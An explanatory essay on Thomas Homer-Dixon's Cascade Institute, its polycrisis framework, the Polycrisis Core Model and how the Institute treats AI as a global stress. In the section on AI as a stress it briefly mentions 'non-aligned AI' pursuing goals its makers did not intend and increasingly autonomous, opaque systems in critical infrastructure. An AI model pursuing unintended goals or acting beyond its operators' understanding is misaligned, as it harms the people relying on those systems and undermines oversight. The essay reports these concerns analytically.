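# The Cascade Institute and Thomas Homer-Dixon on polycrisis and the place of AI in it

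## What is a polycrisis, and how does one crisis lead to another?

Thomas Homer-Dixon is a Canadian political scientist who founded and directs the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in Victoria, British Columbia. He became known in the 1990s for his work on environmental scarcity and conflict, which he brought together in *Environment, Scarcity, and Violence* (1999). He argued there that shortages of cropland, fresh water and forests seldom cause wars between states but do help to cause violence inside poor countries, mostly indirectly, by causing migration, shrinking economies and weakening governments. His later books, including *Commanding Hope* (2020), examined the prospects of whole societies. At the Institute, he and his colleagues study the same kind of indirect causation on a planetary scale. They call their subject polycrisis, meaning several crises in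 different global systems, such as food, energy, health and the economy, that cause and worsen one another. According to the Institute's *Polycrisis* page, the team is building a mapping tool to explore possible states of the planet in 2040.

Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s. Jean-Claude Juncker, as president of the European Commission, later applied it to Europe's troubles with migration, finance and Brexit. The historian Adam Tooze made it popular in 2022, and by January 2023 people were using it widely and loosely at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues tried to give it a definite meaning in *Global polycrisis* (2024), a paper in the journal *Global Sustainability* that is the basis of the Institute's framework.

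### Definitions

Lawrence and colleagues define a crisis as a sudden event or series of events that seriously harms a large number of people in a fairly short time. They define a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly damages humanity's prospects. The crises must affect each other strongly enough that their joint harm differs from what they would have done separately, and usually exceeds it. A war and a pandemic do not qualify just because they happen in the same year. Lawrence and colleagues do not try to estimate the difference in harm, which depends on what would have happened if the same crises had not interacted, something nobody can observe.

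A polycrisis differs from both systemic risk and existential risk. Systemic risk is the chance that a whole system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. Researchers usually use that term for potential harm in one or two systems, whereas a polycrisis is harm already under way across several. Lawrence and colleagues also shift attention from the complexity of the risks to the complexity of the systems that produce them. They use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction. A polycrisis could become that severe, but it could also be a long decline in the quality of life that kills comparatively few people. An asteroid strike, however deadly, would not be a polycrisis in itself, because a polycrisis involves more than one crisis.

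Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Polycrisis*, agree with much of the Institute's framework but place the crisis earlier, when risk is high and rising and somebody has to decide what to do. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, which is hard to count as a crisis under the Institute's definition because the mass harm never came. The advantage of the Institute's definition is that an observer can check whether many people have suffered, and politicians find it harder to declare a crisis whenever it suits them. However, the definition applies only after the best moment for prevention has passed.

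### The ball and the basin

In the Institute's stress-trigger-crisis model, a single crisis has two kinds of cause. Stresses, such as growing inequality, climate heating or an ageing population, act over years or decades. Triggers, such as a bankruptcy, an assassination or a storm, take seconds to weeks. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024), a guide for governments and firms, divides stresses into pressures that build up, like the grievances before a revolt; contradictions, as when unregulated markets produce the pollution and inequality that undermine the stability markets need; and vulnerabilities that a system acquires as it grows more complex.

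A ball in a landscape of valleys can illustrate how stresses and triggers combine. The ball's horizontal position stands for the state of the system, and its height stands for instability, so it tends to roll downhill. Everyday events keep jostling the ball, but stabilising feedbacks (processes by which a change sets off its own correction) pull it back towards the bottom. As long as it stays in its valley, or "basin of attraction", the system behaves within a familiar range. Stresses weaken the feedbacks, which makes the basin shallower. A trigger then knocks the ball over the rim, and it may be so small that it would have passed unnoticed when the basin was deep.

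The crisis lasts from when the ball leaves one basin until it falls back or settles in another. If it falls back into a basin that is still shallow, another crisis is likely. A new basin may be better than the old one or much worse, and the model does not imply that stability is good. Slavery and imperialism did immense harm for long periods by working normally, so Lawrence and colleagues do not class them as crises.

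The Cascade Institute uses the financial crisis of 2008–09 as an example. Two stresses had been building for years. Global trade was growing in opaque financial instruments that depended on overvalued housing, and the big financial institutions held so many of the same instruments that trouble at one meant trouble at the others. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers then triggered a cascade of defaults. The world economy remained unstable until central banks rescued major commercial banks, slashed interest rates and poured money into national economies. It then settled into a different state from the one before the crisis, with weak demand, low growth and exceptionally low interest rates, and stayed there until the Covid-19 pandemic. In the institute's view, rising inequality and global heating have continued to make the world economy less stable since then.

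They also describe the episode as a polycrisis. The crash combined with limits on oil supply and long-running strains in food production, and bankruptcies, rising food prices and political unrest followed around the world.

The model's diagram has a multiplication sign between stresses and trigger, meaning that a crisis needs both and that the trigger multiplies the effect of the stresses. The sign is shorthand, since nobody has put numbers on either side. Taken literally, it would mean that no shock could dislodge an unstressed system, but the picture of the ball plainly allows a big enough shock to do so.

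The Institute's researchers concentrate on stresses because these move slowly enough to study, while triggers are plentiful and nearly unpredictable. Lawrence (2024), in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*, a commentary on the paper, gives the example of Canada's 2023 wildfires. Several politicians blamed lightning and careless campers and would not discuss the warming that had dried out the forests, which Lawrence calls "trigger fixation". He also admits that people can often dispute which cause is the stress and which is the trigger. One of his own examples is open to this dispute, because he treats the flight of Syrian refugees to Europe in the mid-2010s as a trigger, although it went on for many months and he defines triggers as events lasting weeks at most.

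### From one system to another

Trouble spreads from one system to another through what Lawrence and colleagues call vectors. They name four: energy, matter, information, and living things such as viruses. Vectors move along conduits, which include shipping and air routes, pipelines, power grids, telecommunication networks, supply chains and financial markets. A hurricane uses several vectors at once. Its wind carries energy, its floodwater is matter and spreads pathogens, and news of it may panic people into making bad decisions. Interrupting a vector can also do harm, as when a power cut leaves homes unheated in winter.

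The conduits grew greatly between 1980 and 2020. Air freight increased sixfold, the number of air passengers nearly tripled, and internet use went from almost nobody to 60 per cent of the world's population. In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, a 2023 article for *Vox*, Homer-Dixon adds sameness as another factor. A blight spreads easily through a field of genetically identical corn and hurts every stalk equally. He thinks the human population is now much like that field, and that financial instruments, software and staple crops are also becoming more alike. Cholera took years to spread around the world in the nineteenth century, influenza took months in 1918, and a new pathogen now takes weeks.

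Stresses, triggers and crises in different systems can connect in six ways, and Lawrence and colleagues illustrate each.

| Interaction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common stresses | One stress weakens two or more systems | An ageing population burdens healthcare and also shrinks the workforce |
| Common triggers | One event sets off crises in several systems | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the sanctions that followed, disrupted both energy and food |
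| Interacting stresses | A stress in one system worsens a stress in another, and sometimes the reverse | Food insecurity leaves poor families less to spend on education and enterprise; the resulting poverty makes food harder to afford |
| Stress to trigger | A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | Climate heating disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, until a virus crosses over |
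| Crisis to stress or trigger | A crisis in one system worsens a stress or sets off a trigger in another | Covid-19 deepened inequality, and government spending in response triggered inflation |
| Crisis to crisis | Two crises change each other's course | A security crisis draws money and attention from climate action; the climate crisis sharpens conflict over resources |

The shorter guide by Lawrence and colleagues lists only four of these because it includes common stresses under interacting stresses and leaves out common triggers.

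The six interactions combine into three broader pathways, which Lawrence and colleagues borrow from ecology. Rocha and colleagues (2018) had identified them by comparing thirty abrupt changes in ecosystems. In one, common stresses can disrupt several systems at about the same time, even if none of the resulting crises triggers the others. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that such stresses lie behind today's simultaneous upheavals in the climate, energy, international security, the economy and the information system, and they attribute the upheaval in the information system to artificial intelligence. One such stress is that the remaining fossil fuels take more and more energy to extract, which adds carbon to the atmosphere and also strains food and transport, because fertiliser and long-distance shipping still depend on those fuels.

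A domino effect runs in one direction through time. In the main example, growing contact between people and animals lets a virus cross from animals to people, and rapid global transport turns it into a pandemic. The pandemic breaks supply chains, and the shortages combine with existing economic stresses to cause inflation. This might one day lead to bank failures and then a financial crisis, though that last part is conjecture.

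In an inter-systemic feedback, the chain of causes loops back to the system where it began. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals that were already short of money and staff, and failing hospitals make the pandemic worse. Systems theorists call a self-amplifying loop a positive feedback, even when its results are bad, and a self-dampening one a negative feedback. The authors worry most about positive feedbacks between crises, partly because they can leave a government unable to fix either crisis until it has fixed the other.

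### One loop, step by step

Lawrence and colleagues draw several such loops that they believe are forming now, and the central one begins with economic turmoil. Inflation, debt or a shortage of energy or food leaves many people aggrieved. Populist leaders use the grievance to win power, then weaken the rule of law. To stay in power, they stir up nationalism and hostility to globalisation, usually by blaming foreigners, cosmopolitan elites and minorities at home. They then try to detach the national economy from the world economy, which generally makes the turmoil worse. Lawrence and colleagues think voters often reward these leaders rather than punish them, because the leaders can blame the new hardship on the same groups.

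A wider loop runs through other countries. Nationalist regimes take less part in international institutions and cooperate less. Everyone loses some of the gains from trade and joint action, the world economy suffers, and the new turmoil feeds further grievance. The loop also extends to the climate. Less cooperation weakens action on emissions, which leads to more extreme weather and more migration towards rich countries, and then to more nationalism there. Communal violence and war are at the far end of the diagram.

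Each step is plausible. As evidence that the inner loop has already run, the authors list Venezuela, Nicaragua, Russia, Turkey, Zimbabwe, Myanmar and Sri Lanka, but they do not take the reader through any of these cases. Sri Lanka is an awkward choice. Its economy collapsed in 2022, and within months mass protest drove the president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, from office. Economic turmoil brought down a strongman, so the feedback was dampening, at least for a time. Lawrence concedes that the diagrams contain only positive feedbacks and writes that dampening ones are the next step.

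The paper is a scheme for forming hypotheses, and it illustrates causal links without measuring them. Lawrence and colleagues call the six interactions ideal types and a "grammar" for developing hypotheses. They do not estimate how strong any link is, how long it takes to act, or how often it fails to. They reasonably fault the World Economic Forum's well-known risk maps for showing only correlations, taken from surveys of business leaders. Their own arrows assert causes, but the guide by Lawrence and colleagues lists intuitions, alongside datasets and published studies, as acceptable inputs for such a map. The evidence also varies along the chain, and unfortunately the links that lead to the worst outcomes are the more speculative ones. Lawrence regards the causes of the Covid-19 pandemic as well established, and the path from extreme weather through mass migration to violent conflict as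 more speculative.

### The dispute over the idea

At Davos in 2023, the *Financial Times* columnist Gideon Rachman asked whether "polycrisis" meant anything more than that many bad things happen at once and can affect each other. In *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood grant that most people who use the term mean little more than that, but argue that it can and should mean much more. The 2024 paper makes the term more than a buzzword by giving it a definition that excludes some cases. But because the paper only proposes a research programme, it cannot show whether research using that definition will find anything Rachman's description would have missed.

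The historian Niall Ferguson, at the same meeting, dismissed the polycrisis as "just history happening". The columnist Andreas Kluth, in Lawrence's summary, recommended going back to dealing with crises one at a time. Tooze's *On deglobalisation and polycrisis* argues that Ferguson's remark begs the question, because it depends on what one means by history. The Institute relies more on figures in its answer. Homer-Dixon points out that humanity uses six times as much energy as in 1950, that the population has quadrupled in about a century, that people and goods are more connected than ever, and that the Earth now takes in measurably more heat than it gives off. Lawrence and colleagues put this heat imbalance at about 1.36 watts per square metre, equivalent to the energy of nearly a million Hiroshima bombs a day. They accept that there were polycrises in the 1970s and in 2008–09, and claim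 only that this one is unprecedented in its connectivity and its pressure on the planet. The figures show that conditions are new, but not that crises now exceed our ability to contain them, because the connections that spread crises also carry grain, credit and vaccines.

A related complaint is that the idea revives the thinking of Thomas Malthus, the economist who expected population to outgrow its food supply. In *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, Drezner says some of it is the 1970s fear of too many people and too few resources, "gussied up to sound fancy", and he thinks much of the rest is worry about climate change. Lawrence and colleagues reply that he misrepresents them, since they think neo-Malthusians overstate the causal role of population and scarcity. They are mostly right about the mechanism, which depends more on connection than on scarcity. But two of Homer-Dixon's four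 measures are energy consumption and the total mass of human bodies, so Drezner's impression is understandable. Drezner's better argument is that believers in polycrisis assume powerful "negative feedback effects" that may not exist. By "negative" he means harmful, though systems theorists call these loops positive. The paper by Lawrence and colleagues contains no measurements that could answer him.

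Critics on the left object that talk of complexity obscures capitalism's responsibility for the crises. The development economist Güney Işikara holds that such language conceals the totality of capitalist relations, and Farwa Sial makes a similar case. Kelecha, in *Polycrisis and global inequality*, argues that converging crises are a structural feature of neoliberal capitalism and seem new only to observers outside the Global South, which has long lived with them. Lawrence answers that this view may treat capitalism as too monolithic and oversimplify a wide variety of causes. But he concedes the critics' main point, that systems thinking done badly hides who holds power and who benefits, and he says the 2024 paper "merely hints" at the politics. The paper does, however, attribute recurrent crises and much of the world's excess connection and sameness to neoliberal economic arrangements.

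The strongest objection to the framework is that crises also produce remedies. The economist Noah Smith argues that the world economy has buffers that soften shocks, and that a response to one problem often helps with another. Harold James (2024), a historian at Princeton, writes that moments like the present one have tended to bring innovation and then greater prosperity. Yuen Yuen Ang (2024) proposes the word "polytunity" for the opportunity created when old thinking breaks down. Some historical cases support this view. Mark and colleagues describe how colder and icier seas disrupted Danish merchants during the Little Ice Age. The Danish state responded by backing experiments in seafaring and canal building, and enjoyed something of a boom.

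Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis may occasionally dampen another, and that a system near a tipping point can shift to a better state if people intervene in the right place. But they see the real danger in feedback loops that amplify crises. Whether amplifying or dampening loops prevail probably varies from case to case. Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, whose database covers 150 past societies that faced several crises at once, found outcomes ranging from collapse to progressive reform.

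## Does Homer-Dixon expect technology to solve these problems?

Homer-Dixon expects technology to help, but not to be enough. He thinks people are much better at inventing devices than at organising themselves, and that many of the worst problems now require organisation. He made this argument in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) and extended it to AI in 2026.

### Ingenuity and its limits

The idea came from his research on environmental conflict, in which he wanted to know why some societies coped fairly well with shortages of water or cropland and others did not. The management theorist Julian Simon and other "cornucopians" believed that scarcity stimulates invention, so resources have no real limit as long as people use their brains. Homer-Dixon recalls thinking that this was partly true and asking what holds invention back, in the Canada School of Public Service's February 2026 interview *Reflections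 by Thomas Homer-Dixon*.

Homer-Dixon uses "ingenuity" to mean sets of instructions. He writes in *Ingenuity Theory* that people use them to arrange matter and one another in ways they hope will solve their problems. Technical ingenuity produces things like grain that can grow in eroded soil, an example he gives in Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*. Social ingenuity consists of ideas for institutions, such as courts, markets and governments. A society has an ingenuity gap when the ingenuity it needs to maintain its standard of living grows faster than the ingenuity it can supply.

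The need for ingenuity grows because the systems people depend on become more complex, and managing them takes more complex institutions and technologies. *Are We Running Out of Ingenuity?* (Gerrie, 2005) quotes Homer-Dixon's warning against assuming that supply "always increases in lockstep" with need. Supply may lag partly because technical ingenuity often depends on social ingenuity. The Carnegie Endowment (2000), summarising his ideas, gives the example of research and development, which depends on the profit motive and so requires working markets and enforceable property rights.

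Scarcity can therefore hurt a society in two ways, by raising its need for ingenuity and by reducing the supply of it. In Homer-Dixon's account, quoted in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2008) on the physics blog Backreaction, the gap between need and supply leads to violence by the same indirect route he had traced in his work on scarcity. Skilled people and money then leave, which reduces the supply further. The feedback loops in his later work on polycrisis are much like this one.

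The weak point of Homer-Dixon's argument is measurement. In an earlier journal article, also called *The Ingenuity Gap*, he admits that he has no precise measures and calls his argument "heuristic and illuminative, not quantitative". Without a measure, it is hard to tell whether a society has an ingenuity gap until it has failed to solve its problem, and then "ingenuity gap" may be just another name for the failure.

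### Hope, and what has to change

In *Commanding Hope* (2020), Homer-Dixon moved from diagnosis to remedies. The dangers he lists at the start include climate change, inequality, nuclear war, pandemics, shortages of fresh water and clean energy, and incompetent government. He fears that together they could lead to mass violence. He agrees with Steven Pinker and other optimists that extreme poverty, infectious disease and violence have fallen a great deal, but thinks the bad trends are starting to outweigh the good ones. One chapter is titled "The False Promise of Techno-Optimism".

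Homer-Dixon rejects wishful thinking because it helps people deny the danger. He also rejects despair, because people who believe they cannot succeed stop trying. He defends a hope that is honest about the danger, astute about other people's views and motives, and powerful enough to make people act. This hope does not require good odds, and he concedes that "the chances we'll prevail may be small".

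Technology is one part of his theory of change, in which worldviews, institutions and technologies form competing sets that he calls WITs. According to *Commanding Hope*, Science for Peace's chapter-by-chapter review, he compares a dominant set's role in a society to a gene's role in a living thing. He gives most weight to worldviews, following the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who ranked twelve places to intervene in a system and put the power to transcend paradigms first. He thinks a new worldview could now spread quickly because people are so well connected. But when he and his team mapped existing worldviews, they found a surprisingly narrow range, and he called humanity's conversation about alternatives "astonishingly impoverished".

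He also blames vested interests, such as fossil-fuel companies that paid for phony science about global warming. This complicates the ingenuity argument, because when powerful people block an existing solution, more solutions of the same kind will not help.

The argument of *Commanding Hope* hardly involves AI, and none of the book's twenty chapter titles is about AI or information technology. In *Hope has seen better days*, an essay adapted from the book, Homer-Dixon mentions AI once, alongside genetic medicine and robotics, as an advance that seems about to improve "(at least some) people's lives" enormously. The book's opening mentions social media only as a place where anxious people retreat to their friends. Computers, phones and the internet matter more to the argument, as part of the connectivity that spreads both financial shocks and new ideas. These passages don't anticipate the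 worries about AI that he voiced in 2025.

### His doubts about AI

Those worries appear in the Cascade Institute's *Crisis and resilience*, an interview from the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term. Homer-Dixon said that AI greatly speeds up "epistemic fragmentation", in which people come to live in separate realities. He said anyone can use it to manufacture evidence for a false story and turn the story against opponents, and he expected it to worsen polarisation. He also said that nobody understands how AI will develop, and that this leaves room for benefits "we can't see yet, even from AI". He admitted some sympathy for the accelerationism of Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, because people are so creative under extreme stress.

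A year later, speaking to the Canada School of Public Service, Homer-Dixon discussed whether AI could close the ingenuity gap. He said people are good at making laptops and phones but bad at solving large collective action problems such as climate change. He was "not terribly optimistic" that AI would fix this, partly because developers train it on existing human knowledge, which has the same imbalance.

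AI's results in 2026 count against that reason as he stated it, because systems that learned from an imperfect body of knowledge have evidently gone beyond it. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), so the system cannot have been repeating what experts already believed. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a system that correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials.

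But these successes are all on the technical side, where he already thought people were strong. There is also a better reason for his doubt than the one he gave. Developers train models not only on human writing but also on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and mathematics has many such tasks. Nobody can quickly check whether a climate treaty will hold, because each trial takes years and the people involved change their behaviour in response. The results of 2026 therefore fit his claim that the shortage lies in social solutions, but they do not prove it. A technical advance can also make a social problem smaller. For instance, if clean energy becomes the cheapest kind, countries need less agreement to adopt it.

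Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA and a member of the Institute's scientific advisory board, considered a more direct use of AI in *Max*, which the Institute published in 2020. The paper is a thought experiment about whether AI could run an economy better than markets do. Central planning failed in the twentieth century largely because human planners could not gather and process enough information, and Parson asks whether AI could change that. He calls this AI "Max." According to Human Progress, in *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, Max would leave markets in place and use taxes and subsidies to adjust prices until they reflected the harm or benefit that each transaction brings to third parties.

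Human Progress objects that property, prices and profit generate the information an economy needs. This is a serious objection to a planner that replaces markets, but a weaker one to Max, which would start from market prices. Max would supply social ingenuity, which Homer-Dixon thinks is scarce. Its difficulty is political, since some government would have to let it set taxes. Economists have recommended taxing pollution for about a century, and the main obstacle has been resistance from those who would pay, which better calculation would not remove.

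### The Polycrisis Core Model

In the same 2026 interview, Homer-Dixon said he had become more hopeful than he was ten or fifteen years earlier. A major reason was the Polycrisis Core Model, the Institute's tool for mapping possible states of the world in 2040. It has almost 2,000 causal estimates and 11 sub-models, including ones for food, energy, health, the economy and world order.

In *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), each of the 11 systems can be in one of three to five states, 45 in all. A scenario combines one state from each system, which gives 4.05 million possible scenarios. For every pair of states in different systems, the team judged whether the first would promote or inhibit the second, on a scale from −3 to 3. For example, they judged that widespread state collapse would promote the fragmentation of world order, and scored this effect 3.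 The scores for one state's effects on the possible states of another system must add up to zero, so confidence that one outcome will happen has to be balanced by confidence that others will not.

The team then looks for scenarios that sustain themselves. For each system, the software totals the scores that each possible state receives from the states chosen for the other ten systems. If the chosen state has the highest total in every system, the scenario is consistent, and the team calls it an attractor. Homer-Dixon (2026), in *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, works through a smaller example with three systems. The first system is in state B, which has a total of −3, while state A has a total of 3. The third system also has a state with a higher total than its current one, but the gap is smaller. The procedure switches the first system to A. This changes the third system's totals so that its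 current state scores highest, and the scenario becomes consistent. Repeating this for every scenario shows how many end up at each attractor.

The 2025 version had 11 attractors, which the team sorted into three groups. The table shows the rough probabilities from Homer-Dixon's interview next to the share of that version's scenarios that led to each group. About 11 per cent of scenarios are not counted under any attractor.

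| Outcome | The world in 2040 | Information technology | His rough probability | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mad Max | Collapsed states, widespread violence, failed food production | Limited rollout | About 30 per cent, or a third | 13 per cent |
| Illiberal Decline | Much like today, but poorer and more violent | Mostly unmanaged rollout | 30 to 40 per cent, perhaps 50 | 75 per cent |
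| Hope | Strong democracy, low inequality, guided growth, good health | Managed rollout | None given | 0.3 per cent |

If these three groups are the only outcomes, his figures imply that Hope has a chance of very roughly 20 to 40 per cent. His spoken probabilities are best read as his own judgment, because they cannot come from the scenario counts. Those counts are not probabilities, since they give every combination of states equal weight, however far it is from the present world. In *Pathways to the Hope Attractor* (2026), Homer-Dixon says that without intervention today's world moves to the attractor he now calls Deterioration.

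Hope's share has also changed with each version. About 11,000 scenarios led to Hope in August 2025, 52,000 in April 2026 and 67,000 in August 2026. One reason may be that the 2025 version changed all the inconsistent systems at once, while the April 2026 version changes only the most inconsistent one, and only by a permitted step. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar he gave that November, quotes him as saying that these rules "make a difference to outcomes". The rules do not affect whether Hope is an attractor, which depends only on the scores.

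The Institute's own team settled the scores in spring 2025 after 18 months of preliminary work, drawing on data, published studies and expert knowledge. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values influence their judgment, but believe their errors are generally unbiased and will tend to cancel out. That belief is open to doubt, because if the team tended to think that good things promote other good things, their errors would all point the same way, and a world in which nearly everything goes well would come out as stable. Homer-Dixon says the result surprised them, which suggests they did not build it in deliberately, but they could have shared a bias without knowing it. The scores also measure how confident the team is that an influence exists, rather than how strong it is, so a weak but certain effect can count for more than a powerful but doubtful one.

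Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. At the 2025 webinar Homer-Dixon called the model "somewhat crude" and said the team was preparing it for publication in *Nature*. In February 2026 he expected the results to appear that year. In November 2026 the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* page still listed no journal paper on it, though the Institute had released a technical synopsis and slides. In the April slides he wrote that the Hope attractor "is real" and "neither speculative nor aspirational", which is too strong a claim for a result that rests on one team's scores.

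AI has no variable of its own and presumably falls under information technology, whose three possible states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. These states do not distinguish AI from social media or other information technologies. In the scoring, a zero can mean either that the team saw no influence or that they were too uncertain to judge. If they were very unsure how AI would affect world order, the calculation would count it as having no effect.

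Even so, technology plays a large part in the model's best outcome, Hope, which includes breakthroughs in clean energy and farming and a managed rollout of information technology, along with strong democracy and international cooperation. Managing information technology is not enough to reach Hope, since two of the attractors in Illiberal Decline combine a managed rollout with international war. At the webinar, Homer-Dixon said there appeared to be no route to Hope without democracy. He made the same argument in *The Ingenuity Gap*, that technical and social solutions depend on each other.

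He has also used AI to test the model. According to the August 2026 slides, the team taught Anthropic's Claude the model's structure and mathematics and asked it to produce its own scores. After eight hours, 40 per cent of Claude's scores were identical to the team's and 86 per cent were within one point. Claude's version had six attractors, one of them nearly identical to Hope. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because a matrix filled with zeros would also be within one point of every score from −1 to 1, and the slides do not say how many scores fall in that range. Claude also learned from much the same literature as the team. If that literature is as unbalanced as Homer-Dixon says, Claude and the team could agree because they share its errors.

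## Is AI a stress, a trigger or an amplifier?

The Cascade Institute's researchers treat AI as a stress, a slow process that leaves a system less able to recover from shocks. AI has its own entry in the Institute's lists of global stresses, but no variable of its own in the Polycrisis Core Model. The label fits AI's effects on work and energy fairly well, but it fits the technology's progress badly because AI has improved quickly and experts have had to revise their forecasts sharply. AI also worsens several other stresses on the list, and it can produce triggers.

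### From one sentence to an entry of its own

The 2024 paper that set out the framework has one sentence on AI. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and their co-authors wrote that AI was revolutionising the information system, with unclear but probably unprecedented effects on employment, decision-making and security. They did not say whether it was a stress. The guide that Lawrence and colleagues published in April 2024 lists "technological advances" as an example of a stress, along with demographic change and growing resource scarcity.

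AI first has its own entry in an undated, "preliminary" list of 12 global stresses from the Cascade Institute. The entry covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and describes some of their effects as "still nascent". These include job losses in both office and manual work, cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. The entry also names two dangers that do not depend on misuse: "non-aligned AI", which pursues goals its makers did not intend, and "normal accidents" in automated critical systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the phrase "normal accidents" for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, tightly linked systems, however careful the operators are.

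Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, expanded the list to 14 by adding toxicity and economic inequality. Their AI entry covers AI in general and "related breakthrough technologies" such as nanotechnology and bioengineering. It no longer names non-aligned AI or normal accidents, although it mentions AI's increasing autonomy and, in one sentence, existential risk. They divide the world into nine global systems, none of which is an information system, so they moved the origin of AI to infrastructure, which includes communication networks. In August 2026 the Cascade Institute's polycrisis page still carried both lists and no newer one.

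Lawrence and colleagues chose the 14 stresses by surveying recent risk reports from insurers, consultancies, governments and international bodies. They kept the issues that met their definition of a global stress and looked most threatening. This method can introduce a bias they criticised in the 2024 guide, where they complained that survey-based risk lists follow the headlines. They noted that only four of the World Economic Forum's top ten risks for 2023 were still in its top ten a year later. AI was constantly in the headlines by 2025, so its presence in other organisations' reports is weak evidence that it belongs on the list, and the case for including it has to rest on the definition.

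The definition of a global stress has four criteria. The stress must be a process, rather than a single event such as the bursting of an asset bubble. It must demonstrably weaken a system's ability to recover, so that recovery takes longer or costs more. It must operate over years or decades. And it must span several continents or affect most of humanity. AI is clearly a process with global reach. It is much less clear whether AI has already made recovery harder, or whether it is slow in the way the Institute's model requires.

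### How AI strains six systems

The AI profile begins with infrastructure. Hospitals, energy suppliers and firms in supply chains are handing more of their operations to AI systems that are opaque, lightly regulated and increasingly autonomous. When such a system fails, its operators may not be able to tell why. Lawrence and colleagues cite a survey in which most experts doubted that AI would be able to explain its decisions truthfully and intelligibly by 2028. AI also makes cyberattacks on this infrastructure more dangerous.

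AI affects the economy mainly by displacing labour. When earlier machines took over some tasks, people moved on to more sophisticated ones, but AI could eventually outdo people at those too. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2025 estimate of present jobs, the International Labour Organization found that only one person in four had an occupation exposed to displacement. AI also widens the gap between people who can use it and people who cannot, and biased algorithms exclude some groups. Depending on how financial firms use it, AI could make markets more interconnected, more opaque and easier to manipulate.

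AI harms world order because governments treat its development as an arms race. Each has a reason to skimp on precautions, and a breakthrough by one could lead the others to miscalculate or escalate. Drones and cyberattacks are already changing warfare, and states compete for the semiconductors and critical minerals that AI needs. AI also gives criminals, hackers and terrorists the means to cause global disruption.

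Within countries, AI strains social order and governance mainly through misinformation. People use it to interfere in elections, spread hate speech and produce deepfakes, all of which reduce trust in institutions. Governments can also use it to conduct mass surveillance and control information, so it may make them more authoritarian.

The effects on energy and food come from data centres. Lawrence and colleagues expect the centres' energy demand to rise by 160 per cent by 2030, which would push up prices and leave less for other users. That figure includes data centres that do no AI work. The centres also need water for cooling, which could leave less for farms and make food more expensive. This link to food is the weakest of the six mechanisms. Its only source is a 2024 article in *The Atlantic* about AI taking water from the desert, and a local water shortage is a much smaller problem than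 a strain on the global food system.

None of this evidence shows that a system now recovers more slowly because of AI. The climate profile comes closer to meeting that criterion, since it includes the $320 billion cost of natural disasters in 2024, less than half of which was insured. The AI profile has forecasts, examples of misuse and many claims qualified with "may" or "could". Lawrence and colleagues make a good case that AI will weaken these systems, but they have not shown that it already has.

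### Worsening other stresses

The Institute treats ideological fragmentation and polarisation as a separate stress, which Lawrence and colleagues attribute to social media combined with deepening ideological conflict. Platforms compete for attention, and their algorithms steer users towards like-minded people, until each group has its own notion of what is true and who counts as an expert. Members then see other groups as dishonest and immoral enemies, a pattern researchers call affective polarisation. Compromise becomes harder, policy swings from one government to the next, and opponents of vaccines or climate action find a ready audience.

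The evidence for the part about social media is thin. Lawrence and colleagues cite an earlier paper from their own institute for the claim that algorithms create these bubbles. They also report that fewer than 30 per cent of people think most others can be trusted, but this figure does not show whether trust has fallen or whether social media lowered it. They themselves note that polarisation in democracies has tended to follow an economic crisis or a corruption scandal.

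AI makes this stress worse by supplying more false material, and making it more convincing, to networks that already distribute it. In *What we can learn about AI from Moltbook*, Collins and Boulos give the example of bots spreading misinformation about the movement for Alberta to secede, and quote the Canadian government's warning that AI is improving the quality and scale of foreign influence campaigns. The two stresses overlap, however, because the algorithms that choose what people see on social media are usually machine-learning systems. On a broad definition of AI, some of the harm that Lawrence and colleagues attribute to social media is already harm from AI.

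AI also worsens the stress the Institute calls geopolitical transition. The American-led order is giving way to one with several great powers, and the old institutions no longer match the distribution of military, economic and technological strength. AI can widen this mismatch by changing that distribution quickly. The transition probably affects AI too, because a government that fears its rivals has a reason to build AI faster and regulate it less. In the Institute's terms, AI and geopolitical transition would be stresses that reinforce each other.

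According to the 2025 report, AI also increases economic inequality and could make finance more tightly interconnected. Its data centres add to the pressure on energy supply, and its use for surveillance could further weaken political institutions. In total, AI may contribute to at least six of the other 13 stresses.

AI is both a common stress, because it strains several systems at once, and an amplifier, because it makes other stresses worse. Climate heating is also both, since it damages crops directly and makes new diseases more likely. Evidence that AI amplifies other dangers is therefore not evidence that it does little harm by itself. For example, a software fault could bring down an automated power grid even in a country with no polarisation and no foreign enemies.

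### Concentrated and dispersed power

Lawrence and colleagues also describe five "generic" stresses, which can weaken any complex system: homogenisation, hyper-connection, concentration, growth and the dispersion of power. They find these easiest to see in the food, economic and energy systems. They do not apply them to AI, but most of the five fit AI closely.

Concentration is dangerous because a shock to one major hub can disable a whole network. Collins (2026) warns in *AI and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* that these institutions increasingly depend on a few American-owned cloud providers. A failure at one provider could stop work at many banks on the same day, even if each bank had managed its own risks well.

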